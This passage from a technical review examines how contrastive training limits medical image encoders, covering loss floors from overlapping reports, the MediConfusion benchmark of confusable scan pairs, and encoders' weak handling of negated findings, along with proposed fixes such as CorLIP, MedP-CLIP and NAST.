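Suppose a quarter of the texts in a batch of 128 are true of the image, so *m* is 32. The identity part pushes the image's own text up by 31/32, or about 0.97, and each of the other 31 true texts down by 1/32, or about 0.03. For web captions, *m* is usually close to 1 because few captions fit other images. The identity part is then close to zero, which may be why the same method works well on web data.

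### A floor under the loss

An encoder that used only clinical content would give the same similarity to all *m* texts that are true of an image. The image's own text could then have a softmax probability of at most 1/*m*, so the loss could not fall below log *m*. With 32 true texts, this lower bound is about 3.47.

An untrained encoder assigns roughly equal probability to each of the 128 texts in the batch, so its loss starts near log 128, or 4.85. Learning the clinical content perfectly would lower the loss by only about 1.39, because 31 other reports are equally true of the image. Removing the remaining 3.47 would require distinguishing the image's own report from those 31.

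Gao and colleagues also compared the sizes of the two parts at the start of training, measuring each by its squared length (its "energy"). The semantic part's share of the total is

$$\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{B(m-1)}{B-m}}$$

If a quarter of the texts are always true of the image, the share shrinks quickly as batches grow:

| Batch size | True texts (*m*) | Loss at the start | Floor (log *m*) | Semantic share of initial gradient energy |
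|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 2.77 | 1.39 | 20% |
| 128 | 32 | 4.85 | 3.47 | 2.4% |
| 1,024 | 256 | 6.93 | 5.55 | 0.3% |

These percentages are shares of the gradient with respect to the similarities. That gradient passes back through all the layers of both networks to update the weights, so a share of 0.3% does not prove that training must fail. But it is a reason to expect trouble with large batches, which normally help contrastive training.

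According to the theory, once the loss reaches the floor late in training, the semantic part is zero, and the encoder can lower the loss further only by using cues that separate one patient's report from another equally true one. These cues could be wording or sentence order in the text, and border markers, medical devices or printed letters in the image. A zero-shot prompt such as "pleural effusion" contains none of the wording cues, so learning them can make the encoder worse at matching prompts with images.

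### What happened in training

To test the predictions, Gao and colleagues trained encoders on 60,000 frontal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, pairing each image with its full report, its impression or a single sentence. With batches of 128, zero-shot performance rose and then fell while the training loss kept dropping. The average AUC over 14 categories fell from a peak of 0.661 to 0.601 with full reports, from 0.681 to 0.611 with impressions, and from 0.682 to 0.665 with sentences.

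Ordinary overfitting seems unlikely to explain the late decline, because an image classifier trained with labels on the same data did not show one. Doubling the training set raised the best peak only to 0.706, and performance still fell afterwards with all three kinds of text.

With batches of 1,024, the encoders learned almost nothing. Their AUC stayed near chance and their loss near its starting value of about 6.93. The same two failures appeared when the researchers switched to SigLIP's loss. MedSigLIP may not have the same fault, because its training included web pictures whose captions rarely fit other pictures.

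Other features of hospital data, such as noisy reports and unusual vocabulary, might cause these failures. The researchers therefore built CLEVR-Radiology, a dataset of 60,000 artificial images with matching reports. Every image shows two cubes, a sphere and a cylinder, which represent anatomy. Their colour, size and material represent findings. Grey, medium and rubber are normal, and anything else is abnormal. Almost 95% of the reports have unique wording, but they describe only 707 patterns of normal and abnormal features.

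Both failures appeared again. Since the researchers had generated every fact, they could calculate the loss floor before training, and performance peaked when the loss was close to it. This is strong evidence that overlapping facts are enough to cause both failures, but weaker evidence about how much of the decline on real X-rays they cause. The researchers also added random coloured patches to the pictures, which gave the encoders an irrelevant cue to exploit.

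A localisation test on real X-rays compared a phrase with each region of the image and checked whether the best match fell inside a box that radiologists had verified. For cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), the success rate fell from 0.394 at the encoder's best point to 0.213 at the end of training. The best-matching region moved from the heart towards markers and devices, as the theory predicts.

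A falling training loss is not evidence that a medical encoder is improving, because the version with the lowest loss was worse than an earlier one.

### Soft targets

One way to reduce the problem is to change the target so that texts from other patients get partial credit, as Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) did in *MedCLIP*. They recorded which of 14 types of finding appeared in each sentence and in each image's labels, then calculated the cosine similarity between the two records. A softmax, the exponential calculation used earlier to turn similarities into shares, converted these scores into targets.

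This method also allowed MedCLIP to be trained on images without reports and reports without images, since any image could be compared with any sentence. On a test with five equally common conditions, MedCLIP was right 59% of the time, compared with 43% for the best earlier model and 20% for guessing.

The method's targets are still crude. Suppose an X-ray shows an effusion and an enlarged heart, and a sentence from another report mentions only the effusion. The sentence is true of the X-ray, but its score is only 1/√2, or about 0.71, because the two records differ. The softmax then shrinks the differences between scores. In a batch of 100 with 25 perfect matches and 75 texts that share no finding with the image, each match gets 1.9% of the target and each of the others gets 0.7%, so the 75 wrong texts together receive more than half. Each match still ranks above the wrong texts, which helps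 explain why the method works as well as it does.

Later methods adjust the training objective in other ways. *Bringing CLIP to the Clinic* (Ko and Park, 2025) combines soft targets with reports altered to teach the encoder about negation. *FaNe* (2025) addresses both compatible texts and easy batches. It uses the similarity between reports to find texts that match an image but weren't paired with it, and gives extra weight to texts that are similar but still wrong.

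But report similarity can be misleading. "There is a pleural effusion" and "There is no pleural effusion" have nearly identical wording but opposite meanings, while a short true statement may be worded very differently from the long report it agrees with. When Gao and colleagues tested an older method that sorts pairs by report similarity, its AUC fell from 0.679 to 0.593 during training, a larger drop than with ordinary training on full reports.

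### CorLIP

Gao and colleagues' correction, CorLIP, counts a text as a match if it is true of the image. Before training, software lists the findings that each report describes as present or absent. During training, "No pleural effusion" becomes a correct text for every image in the batch whose report rules out an effusion, and each image's training target is split equally among its correct texts. The encoder, the batches and the rest of the training stay the same.

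Full reports need a looser rule because they contain many statements. If four of a report's five statements are true of an image, the report scores 4/5. Findings that aren't in the report don't affect its score.

The researchers tried two ways of extracting findings from the reports. CheXbert, an existing labelling program, labelled 13 broad findings. A text-only version of MedGemma labelled 30 narrower ones and distinguished left from right. The researchers also retrained the earlier methods with the same encoders and data, so the scores below differ from those in the original papers. The last column gives the success rate on the localisation test across all phrases.

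| Training target | Text used | MIMIC-CXR AUC, best → final | CheXpert AUC | VinDr AUC | Localisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | Sentences | 0.682 → 0.665 | 0.821 | 0.831 | 30.7% |
| MedCLIP (Wang and colleagues) | Sentences | 0.774 → 0.772 | 0.809 | 0.828 | 32.3% |
| Ko and Park | Reports | 0.789 → 0.779 | 0.835 | 0.841 | 35.8% |
| CorLIP with CheXbert | Sentences | 0.816 → 0.814 | 0.856 | 0.837 | 37.7% |
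| CorLIP with MedGemma | Sentences | 0.758 → 0.758 | 0.866 | 0.873 | 41.6% |

CorLIP almost eliminates the late decline when it trains on sentences, but so does MedCLIP, which is four years older. CorLIP's lead on MIMIC-CXR also depends on CheXbert, whose categories closely match the test's; with MedGemma instead, it scores below both earlier methods. The results on CheXpert and VinDr are more persuasive, because the encoders never trained on either collection and the MedGemma version of CorLIP does best on both.

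The correction also made large batches usable, but only for training on sentences. With the MedGemma version, peak AUC rose from 0.711 at a batch size of 16 to 0.770 at 512, and was 0.757 at 2,048. With full reports or impressions, training still failed at 1,024. For impressions, AUC fell even at 128, from 0.790 to 0.725 with CheXbert.

On three-dimensional CT scans, more than two thirds of the improvement came from training on single sentences instead of full reports. Ordinary training reached an AUC of 0.679 with full reports and 0.758 with single sentences, and CorLIP raised the single-sentence result to 0.793. A developer who cannot parse reports reliably could still get most of the gain by training on sentences without the correction.

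### How far to trust the correction

CorLIP takes the facts about an image from its report, so a finding that the radiologist missed produces a wrong target. Parsing the report adds errors. In the X-ray experiments, the researchers counted uncertain findings as absent, so "no effusion" would count as a correct text for an image with a report containing "possible effusion".

The list of findings also determines which distinctions training rewards. CheXbert does not separate left from right, so CorLIP treats "left pleural effusion" as true of an X-ray with fluid on the right. The encoder may still learn the difference from other evidence, but the corrected target no longer rewards it. If the list is very detailed, few texts match exactly, so the target becomes almost the same as in ordinary training.

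The paper is a new preprint, and another group needs to replicate its results. The researchers did not repeat their runs with different random seeds, so small gaps in the table may be due to chance. They also used test results to choose the best point on MIMIC-CXR, which makes the peaks slightly too high and the declines slightly too large. This is acceptable for studying how training unfolds, and it cannot explain a gap as large as the 0.13 between CorLIP and ordinary CLIP. They did not test report generation or fine-tuning for other tasks, so it is unknown whether a better target would improve Med-VQA answers.

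Another approach is to train without wrong matches. *Non-Contrastive Vision-Language Learning* (2026) presents NOVA, which trains an image encoder to predict the embedding that a frozen medical text encoder gives the report. Another loss term spreads out the image embeddings so that the encoder cannot give every X-ray the same one. NOVA outperformed several standard methods at zero-shot classification on three chest X-ray benchmarks, and its results varied less from run to run. It never pushes a compatible text away from an image, but it depends heavily on the text encoder. If that encoder gives two clinically different reports nearly the same embedding, NOVA trains the image encoder to do the same with their X-rays.

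## What happens when the encoder treats two different images as alike?

An encoder makes a similarity error when it gives two clinically different scans nearly the same embedding, or gives clinically matching scans very different ones. In the first case, a language model that depends on the encoder will tend to give the same answer for both scans. If the correct answers differ, that answer is wrong for at least one patient.

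Researchers looked for such pairs first in everyday photographs and later in scans. In *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), Shengbang Tong and colleagues collected "CLIP-blind pairs", images that CLIP embeds close together although their low-level visual features differ. People then described the differences within each pair. *MediConfusion* (Sepehri, Fabian and colleagues, 2025) recounts that multimodal language models had trouble with simple facts about photographs, such as whether the ground was wet or a flag was blowing.

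Sepehri and colleagues wanted a medical version of this test, but only radiologists can describe how two scans differ, and their time is expensive. So they automated most of the work and had a radiologist check the result.

### Building the pairs

The images came from ROCO, a collection of about 80,000 captioned radiology images from published articles. The researchers sampled pairs at random and kept those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 in BiomedCLIP and at most 0.75 in DINOv2. DINOv2 is an encoder trained on images without captions, and the researchers treated a low DINOv2 similarity as a sign that two images looked different. They chose BiomedCLIP because it had more medical training than any other public encoder of its type, so if it could not tell two images apart, ordinary CLIP probably could not either.

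The two thresholds correspond to angles of about 26 and 41 degrees, but similarity scores from different encoders have no common scale. The thresholds are therefore a practical filter and don't measure how much information BiomedCLIP lost. When the researchers reversed the search, they found pairs that DINOv2 rated more alike than BiomedCLIP did, so DINOv2 is not a gold standard either.

Images with captions shorter than 100 characters were dropped. GPT-4 was given the captions for each remaining pair and told to write one question with two answer options, with a different option correct for each image. A radiologist then scored every question from 1 to 10 for correctness, relevance and language, and revised the wording. Only pairs whose questions both scored at least 5 were kept, which left 176 pairs, or 352 questions, in nine areas of radiology.

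### How the scoring works

The main score is set accuracy, the share of pairs for which a model answers correctly for both images. Individual accuracy counts each image separately. The "confusion" score is the share of pairs for which the model picks the same option for both images.

A model that flips a coin for each image gets both right with probability 1/2 × 1/2, so its expected set accuracy is 25%. A model that always gives both images the same answer is right about exactly one image in each pair. Its individual accuracy is 50%, the same as the coin's, but its set accuracy is 0%. As long as every answer is valid, the three scores are tied together:

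$$\text{individual accuracy}=\text{set accuracy}+\tfrac{1}{2}\times\text{confusion}$$

GPT-4o, for example, got both images right in 33 of the 176 pairs (18.75%) and both wrong in 11. In the other 132 pairs (75%), it chose the same option twice, so it got one image right. In total, it answered 66 + 132 = 198 of 352 questions correctly, or 56.25%.

GPT-4o was right more often than random guessing would be on individual images, but it scored below chance on pairs because it so rarely changed its answer when the image changed. A set accuracy below 25% therefore doesn't mean that guessing would give better answers about a single patient.

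### Scores on MediConfusion

Sepehri and colleagues tested 13 models. Some of them cannot follow a multiple-choice format, so the researchers extracted the open models' answers in up to four ways, such as asking for a letter or comparing the probabilities of the two full answers. The table shows selected results, using whichever method gave each model its highest set accuracy.

| Model | Set accuracy | Individual accuracy | Same answer for both images |
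|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same answer | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| LLaVA-Med | 1.14% | 49.72% | 97.16% |
| RadFM | 5.68% | 48.58% | 85.80% |
| GPT-4o | 18.75% | 56.25% | 75.00% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19.89% | 51.14% | 58.52% |
| o1 | 21.59% | 57.95% | 72.99% |
| Coin flip for each image | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.55% | 61.93% | 67.05% |

LLaVA-Med got two pairs right. All three medical models in the test, including LLaVA-Med, had trained on a collection that includes these images and their captions. One image has the correct answer printed on the scan, but none of the medical models could reliably use it.

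According to the paper's abstract, all available models perform below random guessing, but Gemini 2.0 Flash's score of 29.55% is above it. The sentence is probably left over from an earlier version. It also appears on the project page that USC (2024), the university of three of the four researchers, published in September 2024, when the best score was 19.89%. Gemini's lead over guessing is small, though. With only 176 pairs, random guessing would score between about 19% and 31% in 95 of 100 attempts.

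GPT-4o gave different answers for the two images in 44 pairs and got both right in 33 of them, or 75%, where guessing would give 50%. When o1's answers differed, it got both right in about 81% of pairs. So the image features carried some usable difference between the images, at least for these pairs.

Sepehri and colleagues suggest that the Gemini models may be able to distinguish the images but lack the medical knowledge to answer correctly. That explanation fits Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was right in only about half of the pairs where its answers differed. It fits Gemini 2.0 Flash less well, because that model was right in more than 80% of such pairs. Its published scores are slightly inconsistent, but the figure is above 80% however they are interpreted.

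Rewording the prompt made little difference to GPT-4o's average set accuracy, which stayed between 17% and 21% across 11 versions. Taking the most frequent of ten answers raised it to 23.3%, and using 100 answers gave no further gain.

### Newer models

All of these models are now old, and nobody appears to have published MediConfusion scores for a model released in 2026. *DoubleTake* (Patel and Patel, 2026) reports the newest results, which come from testing GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 2.0 again with a different questioning method. It is therefore unclear whether current models still score near 20%, or whether they have solved the problem.

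GPT-5's errors provide some indirect evidence. *Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026) used a language model to grade 6,425 steps of GPT-5's reasoning about medical cases. The grader judged 1,509 steps to be wrong and classed about 64% of those as errors in understanding an image, far more than as errors of reasoning or medical knowledge. It may have misclassified some steps, and the label covers any misreading of an image, whether or not the encoder caused it.

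### Four kinds of confusion

Sepehri and colleagues sorted the differences that their questions test into four patterns. In the first, models confuse normal anatomy with disease. One example is atlantoaxial dislocation, in which the top two vertebrae of the neck are out of alignment and may press on the spinal cord. A model that gives the same answer for this and for a normal neck has either missed an emergency or reported one in a patient whose neck is normal.

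The second pattern concerns how bright a lesion looks on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). Fluid is bright on T2-weighted images, a common type of MRI. This helps radiologists tell a fluid-filled cyst, which may be harmless, from a solid mass, which may need a biopsy.

The third category is blood vessels. Models mistake aneurysms (bulges in a weakened artery wall) for normal vessels or other malformations, and confuse a partly narrowed coronary artery with a completely blocked one.

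The fourth is medical devices. Models overlook stents, the small tubes that hold an artery open, or confuse one type with another, and they have trouble telling whether a guidewire is present during a procedure. On another benchmark, *Medical-Checklist* (2026), LLaVA-Med scored 51.51% in the medical-device category and MedCLIP scored 49.32%, about the same as guessing (50%). Two variants of LLaVA-Med reached 66% and 67%, so the weakness can be reduced.

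The four patterns describe the questions better than they describe the models' mistakes. The researchers gave GPT-4o the captions and questions for 100 pairs, told it that an embedding model confuses the images, and asked for general patterns, which the radiologist then corrected. They did not count errors by pattern. Their results by body area even suggest that vascular questions were easier than average for the best models, with set accuracy of 34.25% for GPT-4o and 39.73% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The highest score in any area, 42.86% in nuclear medicine, was three pairs out of seven.

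### Is the encoder at fault?

The best evidence against the encoder comes from an easy version of the benchmark. Sepehri and colleagues made 988 pairs in the same way, except that the BiomedCLIP similarity was at most 0.4. GPT-4o's set accuracy on these pairs was 98.38%, and LLaVA-Med's was 34.21%. No radiologist checked the easy questions, so the researchers also made an unchecked version of the hard benchmark. GPT-4o scored 18.01% on the unchecked version, almost the same as on the checked version.

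BiomedCLIP similarity therefore predicts very well which pairs GPT-4o will get wrong, but it also predicts how hard the question is. Images that BiomedCLIP places far apart may show different body parts, in which case recognising the body part is enough to answer. Images that it places close together probably need a finer distinction and more medical knowledge. The researchers acknowledge both explanations, but the comparison cannot distinguish between them.

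In a second experiment, which tested the encoder more directly, the researchers trained LLaVA-Med on 84 of the pairs, updating the language model and the connecting layer but keeping the image encoder frozen. A language model with seven billion parameters should be able to memorise 84 pairs if it can tell the images apart. Yet even after up to 1,000 passes through the data, LLaVA-Med did not reach 100% set accuracy on the training pairs. On the 92 held-out test pairs, its set accuracy rose from 0% to about 20%, still below chance. Sepehri and colleagues concluded that only a better image encoder could solve the benchmark.

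Their own experiment casts doubt on this. They retrained LLaVA-Med with DINOv2's features added to those from CLIP. The pairs had been chosen partly because DINOv2 encoded their images differently, so the language model now received features that distinguished the two images. Set accuracy rose from 1.14% to 2.84%, or from two pairs to five, and LLaVA-Med still gave the same answer to both images in about 95% of pairs.

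The two experiments are compatible if the system needs more than one change. Adding DINOv2 as a second encoder did not fix LLaVA-Med, possibly because DINOv2 captured differences that are easy to see but irrelevant to the question, such as framing or contrast. Or the features may have contained the right differences, but the training didn't teach the language model to use them.

Non-contrastive encoders can have the same fault. RadFM, a medical model with a different type of image encoder, got only 5.68% of pairs right. Its encoder also gives the paired images high similarity, as does ordinary CLIP. So the evidence supports the general claim that medical image encoders miss some clinically important differences, but it doesn't show that contrastive training is the only or main cause. The evidence for blaming contrastive training is even weaker for the proprietary models, because their encoders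 are undisclosed.

The similarity scores for CLIP and RadFM are also imperfect evidence, because Sepehri and colleagues averaged the features of all the patches in each image, which can hide differences. If one image has the values 1 and 3 in two patches, and another has 3 and 1 because the bright spot is in the other patch, both average 2. A language model that receives every patch could in principle still distinguish the two images.

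None of the scores is an error rate for a clinic. About 80,000 images can form 3.2 billion pairs, so a search would find difficult pairs even if they were very rare. The result also depends strongly on which pairs the researchers select. GPT-4o scored 18.75% on hard pairs and 98.38% on easy ones. An estimate for a hospital would need the mix of scans it receives and the questions its doctors ask. A human score would also help as a comparison, but the paper doesn't give one.

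### Training the encoder on look-alikes

The usual remedy for batches that are too easy is to add hard negatives, meaning wrong matches that closely resemble the right one. There seem to be no published MediConfusion results for an encoder trained this way, so the effect of hard negatives on these errors is unknown.

Choosing hard negatives is also difficult, because two scans with a BiomedCLIP similarity of 0.9 may show the same disease. Developers need information from outside the encoder to avoid pushing such pairs apart.

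Published case reports are one such source. Doctors who describe an unusual patient often cite earlier reports of similar ones, and Shmueli, Bressem and Hope (2026) used these citations to find similar images in *A dataset of clinically similar image pairs from citation-linked case reports*. They used language models to compare the text of each pair of linked reports and match images whose captions described the same type of scan, body part and abnormality. The models did not process the images, so an image encoder's mistakes could not affect the matching. The resulting dataset, PMC-PaIR, has 86,144 image pairs. Two experts who reviewed a sample judged most pairs to match and found none with different diagnoses.

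Fine-tuning BiomedCLIP on these pairs improved retrieval in every category of scan, anatomy and diagnosis that Shmueli and colleagues tested. In their example, the query is a CT image of an aneurysm in the artery that supplies the spleen. Among 7,844 candidates, the original BiomedCLIP ranked the one matching image 29th, and the fine-tuned version ranked it first. Other images in the top five before or after fine-tuning showed a torn spleen, a stomach tumour and a clot in the aorta. The researchers picked this example to illustrate the method, so it doesn't indicate the typical gain.

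This remedy mainly corrects an encoder that places matching images too far apart. It may also help with MediConfusion's pairs, but that needs a separate test, because an encoder can move two aneurysm images closer together without moving either one away from an image of a normal vessel.

### Pointing to the right place

Another approach is to give the encoder the region of interest along with the image. Many findings are small, and the rest of the image can dominate an embedding of the whole. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MedP-CLIP*, trained an encoder on 6.4 million medical images with 97.3 million marked regions. In 86.9% of cases, the region covered less than 2% of the image. On a grid of 256 image tokens, 2% is about five tokens.

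With MedP-CLIP, a clinician can mark a region of a scan by clicking on a point, drawing a box or outlining an area. The software turns this mark into extra features, and attention layers combine them with the features of the image patches before the encoder produces its embedding. The same scan can therefore have different embeddings depending on which region is marked. Some MediConfusion images instead have an arrow drawn on the picture itself to point at the abnormality, but Sepehri and colleagues saw no clear benefit from it.

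Peng and colleagues tested the effect on Br35H, a set of brain MRI scans with and without tumours. MedP-CLIP's accuracy was 58.61% with no mark, 69.79% with a point and 79.37% with a box. The box raised accuracy by almost 21 percentage points, but BiomedCLIP reached 91.95% on the same scans with no mark. Only a larger version of MedP-CLIP, given both a point and a box, did better, at 92.45%.

A box is also a strong hint in this test. Someone who can draw a box around a brain tumour has already found it, so the scores with boxes do not measure how well the encoder would detect a tumour that nobody had noticed. Peng and colleagues accept that needing a mark is a problem for automated screening.

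The gains in question answering look larger. With MedP-CLIP as its image encoder, LLaVA-Med reached 67.96% precision and 70.36% recall on questions about marked regions, compared with 15.47% and 34.86% for the original LLaVA-Med. However, the new version had also trained on questions from the same benchmark, which has more than 126,000 for training, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the original had too. MedPLIB, an earlier system designed for marked regions, is a more informative comparison. It reached 64.92% precision and 63.84% recall.

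MedP-CLIP can confuse similar-looking structures even when the mark is in the right place. In one published failure, the target is a liver cyst, which looks much like the nearby gallbladder on CT. MedP-CLIP labelled the cyst as the gallbladder when it was marked with a single point, and as the pancreas when it was marked with a box, apparently because the long shape inside the box resembled a pancreas. It gave the correct label only when the cyst was marked with several points. Peng and colleagues did not test MedP-CLIP on MediConfusion, which could show whether a mark makes the two images in a pair easier to separate.

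### Comparing with other images

Patel and Patel left the models unchanged and gave them more images to compare. For each MediConfusion question, their software uses CLIP to retrieve three reference images from ROCO. The first is the closest match to the patient's scan. The second (a "hard negative") is fairly similar to the scan but very different from the closest match. The third is less similar to the scan and is used to check the answer. The model compares the scan with each reference, votes for an answer and gives a confidence score, and the software adds up the votes.

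The full method reached a set accuracy of 27.84% with GPT-4o, 32.95% with o1 and 43.75% with Gemini 2.0. Gemini's score fell to 31.82% without the hard negative. It was 30.68% with the three nearest neighbours as references, so the choice of reference images mattered.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. Patel and Patel report that Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 29.55% without their method, but all three scores they list for it are identical to those Sepehri and colleagues reported for Gemini 2.0 Flash. If the starting score came from one model and the improved score from another, part of the 14-point gain is due to the change of model. The thresholds Patel and Patel used were also the ones that scored best on the test pairs, and other settings scored as low as 36.93%.

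The encoder used to retrieve the references also affected the result. Replacing CLIP with BiomedCLIP lowered set accuracy from 43.75% to 39.77% and raised the share of pairs in which both images got the same answer from 37% to 52%. Patel and Patel think BiomedCLIP returns less varied references. A simpler explanation may be that these pairs are in the benchmark because BiomedCLIP gives their images similar embeddings, so a search with BiomedCLIP is likely to return similar references for both images.

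Most of the improvement came from showing the model both images in a pair together and letting it revise its answers when they were the same or either was uncertain. A hospital could not copy this step, because a doctor with one patient has no second scan selected to have the opposite answer. Without this step, Gemini's set accuracy was 27.84%, slightly lower than the 29.55% listed for asking it directly.

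## Can the encoder tell a finding from its absence?

Similarity errors also occur between texts. Contrastive encoders tend to give similar embeddings to "pleural effusion" and "no pleural effusion", which share most of their words, although only the first describes fluid that a doctor may need to drain. A search for X-rays without an effusion may then return X-rays with one.

Radiologists often write negated findings, because many scans are meant to rule something out. *Bringing CLIP to the Clinic* lists the five most frequent reports in the MIMIC-CXR training data. All five begin with "No", and together they appear 27,229 times. The most common, "No acute cardiopulmonary process", accounts for 15,829 of these.

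### Why "no" has so little effect

Web captions mostly describe what a picture shows, so CLIP could lower its loss without learning what "no" means. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari et al., 2025) calls the result affirmation bias. On one set of everyday photographs, CLIP chose the right description out of four 82% of the time when that description affirmed an object, but only 3% of the time when it negated one.

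Encoders trained on radiology reports have the same fault, which a shortage of negations can't explain because these reports contain many of them. Negations may be too common to help the encoder match an X-ray to its report. "No lung opacity" fits most X-rays in a batch, whereas the name of a disease that is present fits far fewer.

*Bi-MCQ* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes a related problem with fine-tuning on labelled X-rays. Developers turn the labels into sentences, and because most patients don't have most diseases, the encoder sees many easy matches between images and sentences such as "no evidence of disease". When Kim and Lee fine-tuned a model with only affirmative sentences, it improved on affirmative prompts and got worse on negated ones.

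Similar embeddings do not make the task impossible, though. Let **v** be the embedding of an X-ray, **t**₊ that of "pleural effusion" and **t**₋ that of "no pleural effusion", all scaled to length 1. The zero-shot score depends on the gap between the two prompts' similarities to the image, and this gap has a limit:

$$\left|\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{t}_+-\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{t}_-\right|=\left|\mathbf{v}\cdot(\mathbf{t}_+-\mathbf{t}_-)\right|\le\sqrt{2-2c}$$

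Here *c* is the cosine similarity between the two prompts. If *c* is 0.98, the gap can be as large as 0.2, ten times the gap that gave a score of 0.88 in the earlier example. A small difference between the prompts can therefore separate X-rays with fluid from those without, if it lines up with the difference between those images. CheXzero ranked X-rays well with such a pair of prompts. If the difference between the prompts lines up with something else, the negated prompt makes the score worse.

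### Tests on medical encoders

Alhamoud and colleagues built NegBench, a benchmark of about 79,000 examples from photographs, videos and chest X-rays. Its retrieval task uses searches such as "a beach with no people", and a model succeeds if the right image is among its top five results. In the multiple-choice task, the model chooses among descriptions that differ only in what they affirm or deny.

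The chest X-ray evaluation had two simpler tasks of 690 questions each. In the control task, the encoder chooses between "This image shows Lung Opacity" and "This image shows Atelectasis". In the negation task, it chooses between "This image shows Lung Opacity" and "This image does not show Lung Opacity".

Accuracy was lower on the negation task than on the control task, by 15.8% for BiomedCLIP and 33.2% for CONCH. These are almost certainly percentage points, because the paper also reports CLIP's fall from 54.8% to 48.0% in a retrieval test as a drop of "6.8%". If so, accuracy on the negation task was at most 84.2% for BiomedCLIP and 66.8% for CONCH, compared with 50% for guessing.

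CONCH was a poor choice for this test because its developers built it for histopathology, the study of tissue under a microscope. BiomedCLIP's smaller drop is better evidence about radiology, but negation may not explain all of it, since choosing between two diseases is a different task from deciding whether one is present.

Abbasi, Taghipour and Beheshti (2026), in *NAST*, removed this difference. Their benchmark, MedNeg-Bench, has 6,965 pairs of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. The questions in each pair share an image and a correct answer, but one uses negations and the other replaces them with positive descriptions. "No cardiomegaly" becomes "normal heart size", and "no pleural effusion" becomes "sharp costophrenic angles" (the lower corners of the lungs, which fluid blunts). Two radiologists helped choose the replacements.

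All seven medical encoders tested (BiomedCLIP, MedCLIP, PubMedCLIP, PMC-CLIP, UniMed-CLIP, QwenCLIP and BioViL-T) did worse on the negated wording. The paper shows their scores only in a chart, but it gives a gap of 15.4 percentage points for ordinary CLIP.

With the positive wording, an encoder can separate "cardiomegaly" from "normal heart size" by vocabulary alone, because the two phrases have no words in common. "Cardiomegaly" and "no cardiomegaly" differ only in "no", a word the encoder tends to neglect. The replacements are not perfect equivalents, and "device-free chest", for instance, still contains a kind of negation.

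Kim and Lee's results show most clearly how encoders handle the word "no". They had three chest X-ray models rank images by their match with "There is [disease]" and then with "There is no [disease]". If a model handles negation correctly, it ranks images without the disease higher for the second prompt, giving an AUC near 1. If "no" has no effect, both prompts produce the same ranking, so the AUC for the negated prompt is one minus the AUC for the affirmative prompt. The table gives averages over 14 findings in the ChestXray14 collection.

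| Model | "There is…" | "There is no…" | Expected if "no" had no effect | Both prompts combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARZero | 0.811 | 0.429 | 0.189 | 0.773 |
| MedKLIP | 0.687 | 0.340 | 0.313 | 0.562 |
| KAD | 0.788 | 0.242 | 0.212 | 0.602 |

KAD and MedKLIP behaved almost as if the word "no" were missing from the prompt. On CheXpert, KAD's AUC for negated prompts was 0.239, compared with the 0.238 expected if "no" had no effect. CARZero, which compares images and texts through attention layers instead of cosine similarity, responded to "no" but still did worse than chance on negated prompts. All three models ranked patients better with the affirmative prompt alone than with both prompts, so CheXzero's method of comparing affirmative and negated prompts may not work with other encoders.

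### Negated captions and opposing images

The most direct remedy is to train the encoder on negations that matter. *Learn "No" to Say "Yes" Better* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) did this for everyday photographs with a method called CoN-CLIP. A language model rewrote each caption to deny something in the picture, so "A city street with colorful billboards" became "A city street without billboards". The researchers then added a distractor image that roughly matched the negated caption, such as a street with no billboards.

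They kept CLIP's image encoder frozen and trained its text encoder on the average of three contrastive losses:

- The first compares each original image with all the true and negated captions in the batch, and only its own true caption counts as correct.
- The second compares each true caption with all the original and distractor images.
- The third compares each distractor image with all the captions, and the negated caption counts as correct.

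On 40,000 held-out examples, the share of images that matched their true caption better than the negated one rose from 65.7% to 99.7%. This gain may not mean that the model handles negation correctly, because the negated caption is the wrong answer in every example. A model could get nearly every example right by rejecting any caption with "no", "not" or "without".

CoN-CLIP did no better than the original CLIP on NegBench's multiple-choice questions, and Alhamoud and colleagues found that it gave negated captions nearly the same embedding regardless of which object was negated. An encoder with this fault would separate "effusion" from "no effusion" but confuse "no effusion" with "no pneumothorax".

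Alhamoud and colleagues trained CLIP on more varied data, including negated captions that were true. On one photograph collection, this raised its multiple-choice accuracy from 39.2% to 54.4%. Its retrieval score with ordinary captions was 54.2%, compared with 58.8% after fine-tuning on the same pictures with their original captions.

In hospital data, a report that software has altered to deny a patient's effusion is wrong for that patient but may fit others in the batch. *Bringing CLIP to the Clinic* therefore combines altered reports with soft targets. Altered reports alone barely changed zero-shot AUC, which went from 0.812 to 0.820 for pneumonia and from 0.743 to 0.741 for pneumothorax. Adding them to soft targets raised AUC from 0.844 to 0.864 for pneumonia and from 0.848 to 0.856 for pneumothorax.

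Vu and Sheshappanavar (2025), in *Improving Negation Understanding in Medical Vision-Language Models via Contrastive Fine-Tuning*, adapted CoN-CLIP to chest X-rays. They fine-tuned the text encoder of CheXagent, a Stanford model, on 230 X-rays, half of them with a pleural effusion. Each training example combined an X-ray and its prompt with an X-ray and a prompt showing the opposite. In the test, the model retrieved ten images from a set of 70 for each of 99 prompts.

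Retrieval accuracy rose by nearly 15% for negated prompts and for prompts that mixed negated and affirmed findings, and fell slightly for positive prompts. The paper doesn't state whether these are percentage points. Ordinary contrastive fine-tuning raised accuracy by about 10% on the negated and mixed prompts and caused a larger drop on positive ones. This may be partly because it treats every other prompt in the batch as wrong for an image, even when the prompt is true of it. In a balanced batch of 32 X-rays with only two possible conditions, about 15 of the 31 other prompts are true of any given image.

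The researchers also used token attribution to estimate how much the word "no" contributed to the match. Its share rose only from 0.107 to 0.127. The study covered one finding, one image source and 70 test images. Its results justify trying the method on a larger scale, but a hospital could not rely on the method for other diseases, or even for effusions in images from its own scanners.

### Training the layers that carry negation

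Abbasi and colleagues went further by asking which parts of the text encoder process negation. Their method, Negation-Aware Selective Training (NAST), begins with pairs of captions such as "There is severe edema" and "There is no edema", of which one is true of the X-ray. CLIP's text encoder processes each caption in a series of layers. The researchers ran the true caption through the encoder again, but at one layer and one word position they substituted the internal values from the false caption. They then measured how much of the difference in similarity disappeared:

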